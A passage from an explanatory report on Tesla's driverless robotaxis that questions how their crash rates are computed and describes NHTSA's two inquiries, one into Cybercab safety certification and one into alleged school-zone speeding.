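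The mileage figures may also count different things. Reuters presents the 380,000 driverless miles as part of 2.5 million miles that paying customers had traveled, whereas Elluswamy spoke only of miles driven. If Tesla leaves out trips without riders, the driverless crash rate is too high, because it includes crashes on those trips but not the miles. Four of the five May and June crashes with published accounts happened with no passengers aboard. The estimates for monitored cars have a similar problem, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to match.

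The best comparison would come from the early months of 2026, when Tesla ran cars with and without monitors in the same city on similar software. Tesla could compare the two groups on the same streets and at the same hours. The driverless group was tiny at first, so even Tesla might not learn much from that group's crashes, but the company could also count hard braking, near-misses and calls for help, which happen often enough to measure. Tesla has not published such a comparison.

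### NHTSA's response

NHTSA does not appear to have opened an investigation into the driverless crashes. It has opened two inquiries that cover the robotaxis, and neither began with a crash report.

NHTSA announced the first inquiry on 4 September, the day after the Cybercab launch. It concerns Tesla's certification that a car without a steering wheel or pedals meets federal safety standards, and whether Tesla decided that some of those standards don't apply to the car, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). NHTSA extended the response deadline to 30 October at Tesla's request. The inquiry could stop Tesla from deploying Cybercabs if the certification fails, but it concerns the car's design, not how well it drives.

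The second concerns driving. On 23 September, NHTSA received a petition alleging that driverless Model Ys and Cybercabs exceed the speed limit in active school zones, with links to three videos. On 9 October, NHTSA opened a review to decide whether to grant it. The agency estimated that 1,000 vehicles were affected and listed no crashes or injuries. Speeding past a school without hitting anyone does not lead to a crash report, so this possible fault reached the agency through people with cameras, much as the first videos from Austin did in June 2025.
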